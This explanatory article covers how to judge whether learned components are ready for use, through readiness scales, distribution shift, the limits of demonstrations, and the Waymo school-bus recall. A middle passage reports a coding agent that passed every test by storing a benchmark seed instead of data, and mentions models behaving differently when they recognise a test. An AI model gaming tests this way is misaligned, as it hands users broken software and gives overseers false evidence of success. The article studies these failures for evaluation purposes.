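# Judging whether a learned component is ready for use: demonstrations, functional tests and distribution shift

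## Readiness levels, learned components and distribution shift

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the part of a driverless car that picks out pedestrians in a camera image, the model behind a chatbot, and a program that flags suspicious spots on a scan. Before people use such a component, somebody has to judge its readiness, meaning whether it will perform acceptably in the conditions of use. The evidence usually includes demonstrations, in which a presenter shows the system doing its task under conditions the presenter chose, and scripted tests (or functional tests), in which testers fix the inputs and pass criteria in advance. The conditions of use seldom match those of either, and this mismatch is called distribution shift. Engineers were using technology readiness levels (TRLs)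 to grade evidence of this kind long before machine learning became common.

### The nine-level scale

NASA headquarters set out the first readiness levels in the 1980s. Defence agencies and the European Commission later adopted the scale to help decide what to buy and what to fund. It runs from level 1, where researchers have observed and reported basic principles, to level 9, where the system has operated successfully in real missions. Levels 5 to 8 are the closest to a decision to release. NASA's systems engineering rule, *NPR 7123.1D*, defines them as follows.

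| Level | Definition | What the software has done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment" | Run end to end in a relevant environment and met its predicted performance |
| 6 | "System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment" | Worked as a prototype on full-scale, realistic problems |
| 7 | "System prototype demonstration in an operational environment" | Offered all key functions for demonstration, with most bugs gone |
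| 8 | "Actual system completed and 'flight qualified' through test and demonstration" | Performed every function in simulated operational scenarios |

A brassboard is a medium-fidelity unit that uses as much of the final product as possible. A technology moves up a level by passing a validation or a demonstration, and up to level 7 the upper levels differ mainly in where that took place. The operational environment is where the final product will run, which for a spacecraft is space. A relevant environment is the subset of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the risky aspects of the product's performance. For software, NASA adds that the operational platform defines the environment. This makes sense for hand-written code, because whether it works depends mostly on the machine and the other systems around it. A learned component depends at least as much on the pictures or sentences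 it receives, which the definition does not mention.

NASA also sets no failure rate, no number of trials and no limit on how far the environment may vary from the one in the test. From level 4 to level 7, the main success criterion is documented test performance "demonstrating agreement with analytical predictions", and at level 8 the tests must verify those predictions. One of NASA's examples of level 7 is the first flight test of a new launch vehicle.

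For hardware this is less careless than it sounds, because the "analytical predictions" can justify conclusions beyond what was tested. NASA's example for level 5 is a proposed six-metre space telescope that has to operate at 30 kelvin. The engineers built one-metre mirrors from several materials, tested them at that temperature and extrapolated to the full size. They could do this because physical theory relates the behaviour of a small mirror to that of a large one. Learned components usually lack such a theory, so a good result in one environment is much weaker evidence of how they will perform in another.

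NASA's systems engineering handbook describes a TRL as a record of what somebody demonstrated and under what conditions. It warns that what is relevant for one application may not be for another, and that "judgment calls will be required" even with clear definitions. Under the handbook's rules, a proven system drops to level 5, at least at first, when it goes into a different architecture and a different environment. If later analysis finds the new setting "sufficiently close" to the old one, the assessors may raise it to 6 or 7, but it is no longer at 9. This rule would catch a fair number of mistakes with learned components, but it depends on someone noticing that the environment has changed. It also depends on how close the two settings are, which the handbook leaves to experienced engineers to judge.

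### What is different about a learned component

Under NASA's rule, a specification prescribes what a system must do "in a complete, precise, verifiable manner". An engineer can write one for a thermostat, but nobody has managed to write one for recognising a pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. Developers collect images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the component's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels well enough. The labelled examples stand in for the specification, but they are never complete. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, point out that developers use such models for phenomena that people do not generally understand, so testers often have no independent account of correct behaviour to check the model against.

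The training data therefore determine how a learned component behaves. Two teams can run identical code on different image collections and get components that fail in different cases, and reading the code will not reveal which ones.

A learned component's behaviour between tested inputs is also harder to predict than that of written software. Written software can fail on untested inputs too, but testers can read its branches. If a program compares a temperature with 100 degrees, a tester who tries 99, 100 and 101 has covered most of what can go wrong at that point. A neural network, the most common kind of learned component, may have millions of parameters and no readable branches, so correct answers on two similar images don't guarantee a correct answer on a third that lies between them. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, contrast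 this with mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. A target recogniser may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog, and its developers may have had little warning of the point at which it would start to fail.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each pairing of input and right answer turns up, and it splits into two factors:

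P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Distribution shift means that P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and answers, is different in use than in the training or test data. P(X,Y) is the product of P(X), the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given a particular input. It helps to know which factor changed.

For example, a camera above a packing line might photograph every apple and a learned component sort the apples into sound and bruised. X is the photograph and Y is the apple's true state.

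In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the component gets 2% of red apples wrong and 20% of green ones. If 90% of the test apples were red, its measured error rate is 3.8%. If the orchard then starts sending equal numbers of each colour, the error rate rises to 11%, even though neither the component nor what counts as a bruise has changed.

Label shift is easier to see with the factors in the other order, P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y). The share of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the way each outcome typically looks, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a component catches 90% of bruised apples and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. In a normal season 2% of the apples are bruised, so out of every 1,000 apples it accepts 933, of which 2 are bruised, or about 0.2%. After a hailstorm 10% are bruised, and it accepts 865, of which 10 are bruised, or about 1.2%. The customer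 now receives more than five times as many bruised apples per box, even though the component's accuracy on each class hasn't changed.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same inputs now have different correct answers. For example, a supermarket might lower its limit for bruises on apples from ten millimetres to five. If three apples in every hundred have a bruise between those sizes, and the component used to pass them correctly, it now makes three more errors per hundred on photographs identical to the old ones. Some labels on the old test photographs are also now wrong, whereas the first two kinds of shift leave the labels correct and the photographs usable.

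Real changes tend to combine the three kinds of shift. Hail, for example, would probably leave marks unlike ordinary bruises, so P(X|Y) would change along with P(Y). Engineers usually call gradual change drift. Smith and colleagues give the example of a vehicle recogniser that needs adapting as manufacturers bring out new models. They also call this part of an assessment challenging, because it is hard to predict how an environment may change.

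### A readiness scale for machine learning

In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the NASA scale with these problems in mind. They objected that teams ordinarily take an existing model, tune it on their own data and go straight to deployment. Their scale has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, which do not correspond to the NASA levels with the same numbers.

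Levels 0 to 2 cover research, which moves from a mathematical idea to small experiments on sample or synthetic data, and then to work in simulated testbeds or on public benchmarks. At level 3 the code becomes a proper prototype. Level 4 is the first to require real, representative data from the intended use, and Lavin and colleagues report that the differences between clean research data and noisy real data become apparent here. At level 5 researchers hand the work over to a product team, and Lavin and colleagues want this level to be difficult to pass.

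Distribution shift becomes an explicit test item at level 6, where developers must check how changes in the data between development and deployment affect the model. They gather adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors), inputs altered without changing their meaning, and data from different sources. Level 7 covers integration into the larger system. It includes tests on the scenarios most critical to the particular use, and a fixed "golden dataset" on which developers run every successive version of the model. Level 8, "Mission-ready", adds shadow tests, in which the component runs on live inputs while nobody acts on its outputs, and canary tests, which roll out the new version gradually. It ends with the decision whether to deploy. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring for drift.

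Every level ends with a review. The team presents its results against written requirements, and the reviewers either approve the technology or list what is missing. The head of the laboratory reviews alone at level 0. Researchers join the panel at level 1 and engineers at level 3, and by level 8 it includes people representing all the stakeholders. A document that Lavin and colleagues call a TRL Card accompanies the component and records its data, assumptions and known weak points. Their sample card, for a model that classifies brain tissue, reports accuracy above 0.97 on the five main brain cancer types. It also lists as a key assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensors, so the reported accuracy may not hold for a buyer with a different scanner.

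A project can also move back down the scale, which is called a switchback. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint, distinguishes three kinds. A discovery switchback happens when integration exposes a technical gap. In a review switchback, the panel decides to send the project back, often for business reasons. An embedded switchback is built into the process from the start, and sends a deployed component back to level 7 or lower after any change. This is because in learned systems, in a phrase the preprint borrows, "changing anything changes everything". Retraining to fix one fault can create another elsewhere, so the old test results no longer count. A project may not skip levels on the way up, although a team with an off-the-shelf model may begin at level 3.

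All this adds a good deal to the NASA scale. Data requirements appear at nearly every step, changed inputs get their own tests before release, and a component can drop back to a lower level. But it sets no threshold. Each technical requirement carries a risk score, the probability of failure multiplied by a value from 1 to 10, but Lavin and colleagues give neither a method for finding that probability nor a score at which the reviewers must refuse approval. The team decides how different the "different sources" at level 6 should be, and the shadow run has no set length beyond "for a period of time". At level 8, the technology must work in its final form "and under expected conditions", but someone still has to decide what those conditions are. This wording matches almost word for word the older description of TRL 8 in the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels*.

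The evidence for the framework comes from its authors' own projects, with no comparison to similar projects that didn't use it, so it is hard to say how many failures it prevents. The projects do show the kinds of problems it can catch. In one, the balance of false alarms and missed defects in a factory defect detector varied noticeably between sites, and the team added a check for this to its automated tests. In another, a camera network that watches the night sky for meteors produced false detections from fireflies and other insects at its stations in Australia and New Zealand. The safeguard in that case was the monitoring at level 9. The framework's authors compare the scale to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot.

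### Revisions and uses since 2025

Browne and Bailey, writing about military systems, argue that a model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They would keep staged levels but add five gates: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Justified confidence, the gate relevant to distribution shift, calls for error rates across a range of scenarios, possibly thousands of simulated cases, and a decision on whether the resulting risk is tolerable for the mission. The commander still sets the tolerable rate.

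*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the newest attempt to merge the scales, combines Lavin's levels with a European adaptation of the TRLs. It ranks a project mainly by the environment in which its evidence arose and deliberately leaves error rates out of the main ladder. It uses environment rather than predictive performance partly because a panel of language models rates projects from written descriptions, which normally reveal the environment. Known defects in the data or the specification then cap the level. A project loses nothing if its description omits them, which seems generous. The rule on scope is more useful here. A project gets the level that its evidence supports for the breadth of use its makers claim. The apple sorter could therefore hold a higher level if its makers offered it for one orchard's red apples than if they offered it for apples in general.

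Reviewers who apply the scales to AI disagree on what a level measures. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) put sixteen language-processing tools at levels 1 and 2, mainly because their accuracy on aviation maintenance records was so low. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, uses its levels to measure how close a system is to routine clinical use, independent of scientific quality, and accepts a shadow run as evidence for level 5. The same kind of run can qualify for level 7 on Vasquez and colleagues' scale and belongs to level 8 on Lavin's, so a level means little unless the reader knows which scale was used. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a scoping review, keeps the nine levels but separately records whether anyone tested each model on another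 task, dataset or site.

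## What a passed demonstration or scripted test supports

People use a passed demonstration or test to support three different claims. The weakest is that the system can do the task. A stronger one is that it succeeds at some rate under test conditions. A buyer usually needs the strongest, which is that it will succeed at an acceptable rate in use. Problems often arise when people have evidence for one of these claims but announce another.

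### Three claims and the evidence for each

Let s(x) be the probability that the system succeeds in situation x. The system can do the task if s(x) is above zero in at least one situation, and a single success proves that. The success rates in the test and in use are averages of s(x), weighted by how often each situation turns up:

r_test = Σ p_test(x) s(x)

r_use = Σ p_use(x) s(x)

r_use − r_test = Σ [p_use(x) − p_test(x)] s(x)

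One correctly sorted apple would show only that the apple sorter can sort an apple correctly. When the orchard sent it more green apples, s(x) stayed the same for each colour and only the weights on the colours changed.

If s(x) were the same in every situation, the two rates would be equal whatever the mix of situations. A test result carries over to use if the testers drew situations in roughly the proportions that occur in use, or if success hardly depends on the situation. The formula also assumes that the component and the definition of success stay the same. The definition changes if, for example, a supermarket tightens its limit for bruises.

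Machine learning developers usually measure performance on held-out data, meaning examples they set aside before training from the same collection as the training data. This measures how often the component succeeds, but only for that collection. The table compares held-out testing with other common kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Can do the task | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
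| One filmed success | Yes | No | No |
| Scripted test with every attempt counted | Yes | Yes, for the scripted inputs | Only if the script resembles use |
| Held-out data | Yes | Yes, for that collection | Only if use resembles the collection |
| Counted trial at the place of use | Yes | Yes | For that place and period, if nobody picked the cases |
| Random sample of real use | Yes | Yes | Yes, until conditions change |

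### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations have been more useful than this table might suggest. When people doubt that something is possible, one honest success is enough to show that it is. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and people could learn from it without knowing a failure rate.

This holds for learned components too, but a success proves only that the system produced the right output, not how it did so. A language model that solves a published exam question may have worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data. We should expect it to solve a new question of the same kind only if it worked out the answer.

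Demonstrations are also good at exposing integration faults, because all the parts have to run together. Suppose a team trains an image classifier on files that store colours in the order red, green, blue, but the camera on the production line stores them as blue, green, red. The software reports no error, but the classifier does badly. A test of the classifier alone would miss this fault, but a demonstration on the line would reveal it within minutes. It makes little difference to finding such faults whether the component is learned.

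A failed demonstration provides strong evidence against readiness with few trials. If a robot succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of two or more failures in twenty attempts would be about one in 5,300, so an observer who sees two can reject the claimed success rate. Twenty successes in a row are much weaker evidence of readiness, since a robot that fails one time in twenty has a 36% chance of completing twenty attempts without a failure.

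This argument needs two qualifications for learned components. A language model may fail with one wording of an instruction and succeed with another, so a failure is evidence against the system as configured but may reveal little about what the model could do. Developers also tend to retrain a component after it fails, and its earlier passes then no longer count.

The strongest argument for demonstrations is that engineers relied on them for decades and mostly did well. One reason is that they could trace requirements. Developers of airliner software link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, then look for code that those tests never ran. Any such code means that either a test is missing or the code shouldn't be there. This tracing makes a scripted test much more informative, because engineers know which parts of the program it covers. But nobody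 can link a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in rain" to particular numbers among the millions in a neural network.

The other advantage was that physical behaviour often varies smoothly. Suppose that a refrigerator in a room at 20 degrees keeps its contents at 3 degrees, that the limit is 5, and that the inside warms by at most 0.2 degrees for each extra degree in the room. One test then covers every room up to 30 degrees. In general, if the measured quantity f satisfies

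|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L |x − x₀|

and the test at x₀ left a margin m, the system stays within its limit for every x closer to x₀ than m/L. Engineers can often get L from physics. For a neural network, they can calculate a value by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, but in large networks it is usually so big that m/L is close to nothing. That is partly a weakness of the calculation. It is also partly real, since a change to an image that a person can't see may be enough to turn a correct classification into a wrong one.

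Demonstrations are still good evidence that a learned component can do a task and that it works with the rest of the system, and a failed demonstration is still good evidence that the component isn't ready. But a few passes mostly no longer justify concluding that it will work in other cases.

### Selection by the presenter

The presenter of a demonstration chooses the task, the conditions and often which attempts anyone sees. The choice of task can greatly affect the result. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots. The model succeeded every time at picking up pastries with tongs, 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox, 70% at untying a ribbon bow, 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan and 40% at folding trousers.

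A film of one success at each task would look equally good. A presenter who films five attempts at the trousers has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one success to show. The previous model picked up pastries only 5% of the time, but fifty attempts would have given it the same 92% chance. DeepMind measured success rates across more than 200 tasks, which is much better evidence than any film.

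Honest presenters can still select favorable conditions. A team that rehearses for weeks in one room will adjust the lighting, the table height and the model until the task works there, and by the day of the demonstration, success depends partly on the room. Counting every attempt corrects for choosing the best ones, but not for the choice of room. Correcting for that requires someone other than the presenter to choose the conditions, preferably after the developers have stopped making changes.

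### Shortcuts

Independent testers with thousands of cases can still be misled if the component relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer in the data. Researchers call this reliance shortcut learning. A well-known example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, published in 2018 by John Zech and colleagues, who used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

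They evaluated their models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best model, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Much of the explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Given the sizes of the two collections, roughly 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule.

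The neural networks could certainly have used an image's source. One that the researchers trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of images. Possible clues included the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. A rule based on the source is useless in Indiana, because all the images there come from the same hospital network.

Zech and colleagues also tested this explanation directly by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at the two sources. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana, where it hadn't been trained, as on held-out data. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the model scored higher on held-out data but did worse in Indiana.

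The size of the drop is less certain than its cause. Only about 40 of the 3,807 Indiana images (1%) showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained on images from only one of the two hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital they were trained on, so performance at a new hospital doesn't always fall. The networks are also eight years old, so their scores don't show how well current products perform. But a model can learn this kind of shortcut whenever a cue predicts the answer in the collected data but not in use, and testing on more held-out images from the same two hospitals would never have exposed it.

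### Underspecification

In shortcut learning, a component scores well on the test by using the wrong cue. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem in the 2020 preprint *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different components that do equally well on held-out data. These components may behave differently in use, but their test scores give no reason to prefer one to another.

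One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, how many days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak the number of infected people grows approximately as

I(t) = I₀ exp[(β − 1/D)t]

The early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If that difference is 0.3 per day, the values could be β = 0.5 and D = 5, or β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well and would pass a test on held-out days from those weeks. Under the standard equations, however, infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and 40% with the second. Anyone planning hospital beds would want to know which pair is right, but no amount of early data of this kind can show that.

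A neural network has millions of unknowns instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of an image classifier with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies had accuracy near 76%, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the spread was more than ten times as wide. Medical models behaved similarly. Copies of a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina had nearly equal scores overall, but differed much more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

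These are stress tests, with inputs made or chosen to be difficult, and a clinic that never changes its camera need not worry about them. But two copies with the same test score are not interchangeable, so a hospital that tries out one copy and then installs a retrained one has not tested the copy it installed. Because the copies' held-out scores differ so little, a developer who picks the copy with the best score is choosing more or less at random with respect to performance on the new camera.

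### Passing the test without serving its purpose

A test can also go wrong because the people who wrote it left something out when they turned their purpose into requirements. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which somebody asked a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to speed up a key-value store. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a label, or key, and uses the key to retrieve it. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values.

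This worked because the benchmark generated its values from a seed. The agent's program stored the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it. With a real user's data, the program would have returned nonsense or nothing.

Krentsel and colleagues analyse the case with a short notation. Developers have requirements R and a model M of the environment, where "model" means a set of assumptions about the conditions of use and has nothing to do with machine learning. They revise an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it:

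E(P, R, M) = pass

People want P to satisfy their intent I in the real world W. The difference between R and I is the requirement gap. In the example, nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values its users supply. The difference between M and W is the model gap, which arose here because the benchmark's values were predictable and a real user's might not be. Even a mathematical proof that P satisfies R in every case M allows would close neither gap.

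Distribution shift is part of the model gap, which also includes wrong assumptions about hardware, timing and outside services. The requirement gap is separate, because a test can check for the wrong thing even in perfectly realistic conditions.

The database example only partly separates a missing requirement from unrepresentative test data. Krentsel and colleagues are right that more representative data would not have added the missing requirement, but unpredictable values would have made this trick fail the existing tests even without that requirement. Another of their cases separates the two gaps better. Some language models divide their work among sub-networks called experts, and an optimiser had the goal of spreading the load evenly among them. It improved its score by sending no traffic to some experts. Realistic traffic would not have prevented this, because the stated objective never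 required every expert to do some work.

An experienced programmer would probably have rejected a database that stores nothing, however fast it was, which is also why nobody had thought to write the requirement down ("Certainly we didn't!" the paper says). Coding agents can't be relied on to apply this common sense, and they try many more solutions against the same tests than a person could. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that a second agent reviewing the work against the same incomplete requirements may miss the same thing.

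*Reality Is the Final Verifier* also describes a third category, the evaluation gap, in which an implementation violates the written requirements but passes because the tests didn't cover the relevant case. One audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, found that 7.8% of the repairs the benchmark had marked correct failed the original developers' tests. More thorough testing can close this gap in principle. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed, because people discover what they want as they use a system and because the world changes. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. An eight-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can try them all, and the requirement fits in one line. Even then, the result covers only the arithmetic, not power consumption or heat.

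One partial remedy, proposed in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), is to hide the tests from the agent that writes the program. The proposal relies on human approval to catch errors in the requirements, and on evidence from live operation to catch wrong assumptions about the environment. Hidden tests would make tricks like the seed harder to find, but not impossible, since an agent may guess how a typical benchmark generates its data.

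It is harder to say which regularities an agent should be allowed to exploit. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, argue that coding agents now make it practical to generate whole systems to order, avoiding the considerable loss of speed that comes with general-purpose designs such as ordinary key-value stores. An agent that builds for one customer should use patterns in that customer's data. Whether exploiting a particular pattern is good engineering or cheating depends on whether the pattern will still be there in use, which the test can't determine.

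The same question applies to the pneumonia model. Training repeatedly adjusts a component until its answers score well against a fixed set of labels, much as the agent revised its program against a fixed set of tests. In both cases, the result relied on a pattern in the test material that was absent from the intended use. An engineer can read the agent's program and see that it never saves anything, but Zech and colleagues needed X-rays from a third source and a set of experiments to find out what their network was doing. Recent language models add a further difficulty because some can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

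### The humanoid robot at Mercedes-Benz

A current demonstration shows how much evidence a published account can provide. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's new robot model on 10 November and reported results from a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers. The Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

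The demonstration is good evidence that the system can do the task. The robots took brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them, and they did so on working production lines, which is much more convincing than a film from a laboratory. The demonstration was also a good integration test, since two learned models, a robot with many joints and a factory's own containers all had to work together.

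The rate of 96% is harder to interpret because the number of trials is not public. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix, notes that DeepMind did not disclose that number, how long the trials lasted, or the pace of the line. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 make 96%, but with only 25 attempts the true rate could just possibly be as low as about 80%.

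It is also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole containers, because EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives it as the rate for "pick-and-pack operations", which could mean either. Assuming that errors are independent, if the rate is for single brackets, a container that needs ten of them would be entirely right only 66% of the time. If it is for whole containers of ten, the robot handled about 99.6% of the individual brackets correctly.

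The published accounts mention only metal brackets, not how many types there were or who selected them. Mercedes-Benz probably had a say in the kind of work. Before the trial, its production chief, Joerg Burzer, said in WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* that it was important to choose "the right tasks", meaning repetitive and hazardous ones. That is a sensible way to introduce a robot, but it means that the result comes from a task somebody picked as suitable. Brackets are also rigid, unlike the trousers.

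There is less evidence about future use. The trial took place where the robots would work, so the test conditions were closer than usual to those of actual use. According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line, but he gave no figures. The extra training is a reason to expect good results on these brackets, but other parts might need their own few weeks of training. The published accounts do not mention any deliberate changes to the lighting or the position of the bins.

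An online commenter quoted by 智东西 objected that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what matters. How much it matters depends on the kind of failure. A robot that drops a bracket, notices and tries again delays the line by a few seconds. If it puts the wrong bracket in the container and carries on, a worker may discover the mistake when the car is already in front of them. At a thousand operations a day, 4% is forty failures, and the published results don't separate the two kinds.

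## Cases where the evidence looked sufficient and deployment failed

Mercedes-Benz has only just tried out its robots, so nobody knows how well they will perform over a year of ordinary work. Other learned components have been in use long enough to compare the evidence before release with what happened afterwards. Of the four cases here, two involve Waymo's driverless taxis, one a Google system that screens photographs of the eye, and one a sepsis alarm in American hospitals. In each case the developer had much more evidence than a film of one success.

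### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, began driving past buses showing these signals in Austin and Atlanta. By mid-November, Waymo had found a cause, written a fix, validated it and installed it on every affected car.

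In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users are about to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. To catch this sort of side effect, Lavin and colleagues proposed sending a deployed component back to level 7 after any change.

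Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the repair reached the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The report does not describe the validation. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. A week after the last car was updated, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*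 (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers at this task.

The school district in Austin had reason to doubt that Waymo's software repair had worked. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the district's lawyers, lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. These five are weaker evidence against the repair than the district thought, because some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November.

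In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) and the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, both call this a test. Waymo described it to The Independent as "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions, which seems more accurate, since neither side has mentioned any result that would have counted as a failure. The session would also have been a poor test of the repair, because the fault Waymo had diagnosed depended on what the system predicted about a bus in traffic, and a parked bus in an empty car park would probably not have triggered it.

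Hafezizadeh said that the cars committed "another two or three violations" after the session. By the middle of January the district had counted 24. Ten months later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the repair, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA's filing describes "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, and the agency is keeping the total confidential. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

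#### Why the repair did not end the violations

One likely reason is that Waymo's diagnosis covered only some of the failures. It describes a car that stops, or starts to stop, and then sets off too early. In videos obtained by a local television station, some cars did not stop at all, and others passed the first stop arm on the bus before stopping abruptly beside it (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). The Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation also differed from the diagnosis. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, passed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). For most of that manoeuvre, the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded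 nine violations since May 2025. If some of those happened before August, the August update can't have caused them.

The twelve-day staged installation was also too short to show much about whether the repair worked. The Austin cars were committing about one and a half violations a week, so the district would have expected only two or three in that time even with no repair. A count of one or two would have been consistent with either an effective repair or a useless one.

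At least one later failure involved a remote worker. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened. Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

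The software did the safe thing by stopping and asking the worker whether the school bus's signals were active. Its recognition was poor, since the bus's red lights were strobing in broad daylight, but the car would have stayed where it was if the worker had answered correctly. Validating the driving software alone could not have caught this failure, because the system in use included the worker, the image on the worker's screen and the time available for answering. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance some weeks earlier, in its letter of 3 December.

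#### The dispute over how well the repair works

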